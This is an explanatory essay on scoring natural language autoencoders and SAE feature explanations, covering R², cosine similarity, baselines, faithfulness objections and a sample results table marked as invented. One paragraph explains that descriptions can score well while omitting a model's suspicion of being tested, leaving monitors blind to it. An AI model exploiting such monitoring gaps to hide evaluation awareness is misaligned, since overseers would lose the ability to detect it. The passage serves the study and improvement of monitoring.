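The tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one language model describes the activity at a token and another rebuilds it from the description, avoids the problem of adding up features because its score measures joint coverage directly. Their R², calculated with the pooled, centred formula, is 0.6 to 0.8. This is far above the 20% in the example, but the tasks are different. Each description is written for one particular token and can be almost 500 tokens long, whereas the explanation of an SAE feature is usually a sentence that has to work for every text. The model that rebuilds the activity is also trained for that task.

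Before the main training, both models learn from descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw the text up to the token but not the activations. It was asked to describe what a language model reading that text would be thinking about at that point. At that stage the R² is already 0.3 to 0.4, so roughly half of the final score may require little more than what a reader could infer from the text. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* suggests another baseline: reconstructing the activations from the description of a different text. A method that beats this baseline has captured something specific to the text, not only what activations in that layer generally look like.

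Work outside Anthropic has produced similar results. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an R² of 0.70 on a Qwen model, while Anthropic reached 0.75 using five times as much data. But R² scores are hard to compare across models. Of the tools for three Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest R² but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information.

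Some papers use the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the squared error as 2(1 − cosine) when both have length 1, so a cosine of 0.85 means an error of 0.30. If the average activation is close to zero, the variance is about 1 and R² is about 0.70. If the average has a squared length of 0.5, the variance is 0.5 and the same cosine gives an R² of 0.40.

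Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more basic objection. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is true. For example, a description that mentions the king, who never appears in the text, could still help the second model rebuild activity about the dynasty.

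Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have partial answers to this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the R² only slightly, so the information is mostly in their meaning, not in a hidden code. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was noisy. These results make the descriptions more credible as a whole, but they don't let anyone check a particular claim. False claims were also about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

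More recent results support the objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained 12 of these tools on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. In one test, Qwen had to answer a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible method of solving it. The other tested whether the descriptions revealed when a passage from a book was written. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the reconstruction kept improving but these two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful for rebuilding the activity had replaced details useful to a reader.

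They also rewarded true claims directly. Doing this for only the last 50 steps of training made claims about the text much more accurate, with little downside except that the tool detected artificially inserted concepts less often. The descriptions became vague and full of hedges when they did it throughout training.

A set of descriptions can also have a high R² despite a dangerous omission. Suppose a model's suspicion of being tested accounts for 10% of the variance on one token in 1,000. If the descriptions never mention it, the pooled R² falls by only about 0.0001. Anyone who uses the descriptions for monitoring has to test for that information separately.

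### A sample report

*SAEBench* argues that, without a single ideal measure, SAEs need several different ones. The same is true of explanations. For a whole set, a paper should give the number of features tested, the share it kept and why, the formula for the average, and the joint coverage if anyone has measured it. For one feature, the results could fit in a short table. The feature and all the numbers below are invented:

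| Item | Result (invented) |
|---|---|
| Feature | One of 16,384 in an SAE, chosen at random |
| Explanation | "The name of a month used in a date" |
| Test text | Natural web passages that the explainer did not see |
| Score | r = 0.71; R² = 0.44, or 0.50 after rescaling |
| Repeats | 5 draws of 4,000 passages; standard error of r = 0.02 |
| Baseline (token averages) | R² = 0.38; 0.55 together with the explanation |
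| Reference predictor trained on text | R² = 0.81 |
| Newly written text | Active in 19 of 20 sentences with a month in a date, and in 2 of 20 with "may" or "march" in another sense |
| Intervention | Setting the feature to zero lowers the probability of a number after a month from 0.62 to 0.41; a random feature lowers it to 0.61 |
| Known error | The simulator does not mark "Sept." and other abbreviations, but the feature is active on them |

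The explanation does better than the token averages and adds 0.17 to what they explain, but it falls well short of the reference predictor. The abbreviations are an obvious first thing to check. If adding "including abbreviations" to the explanation closes much of the gap on fresh passages, the original wording was too narrow.
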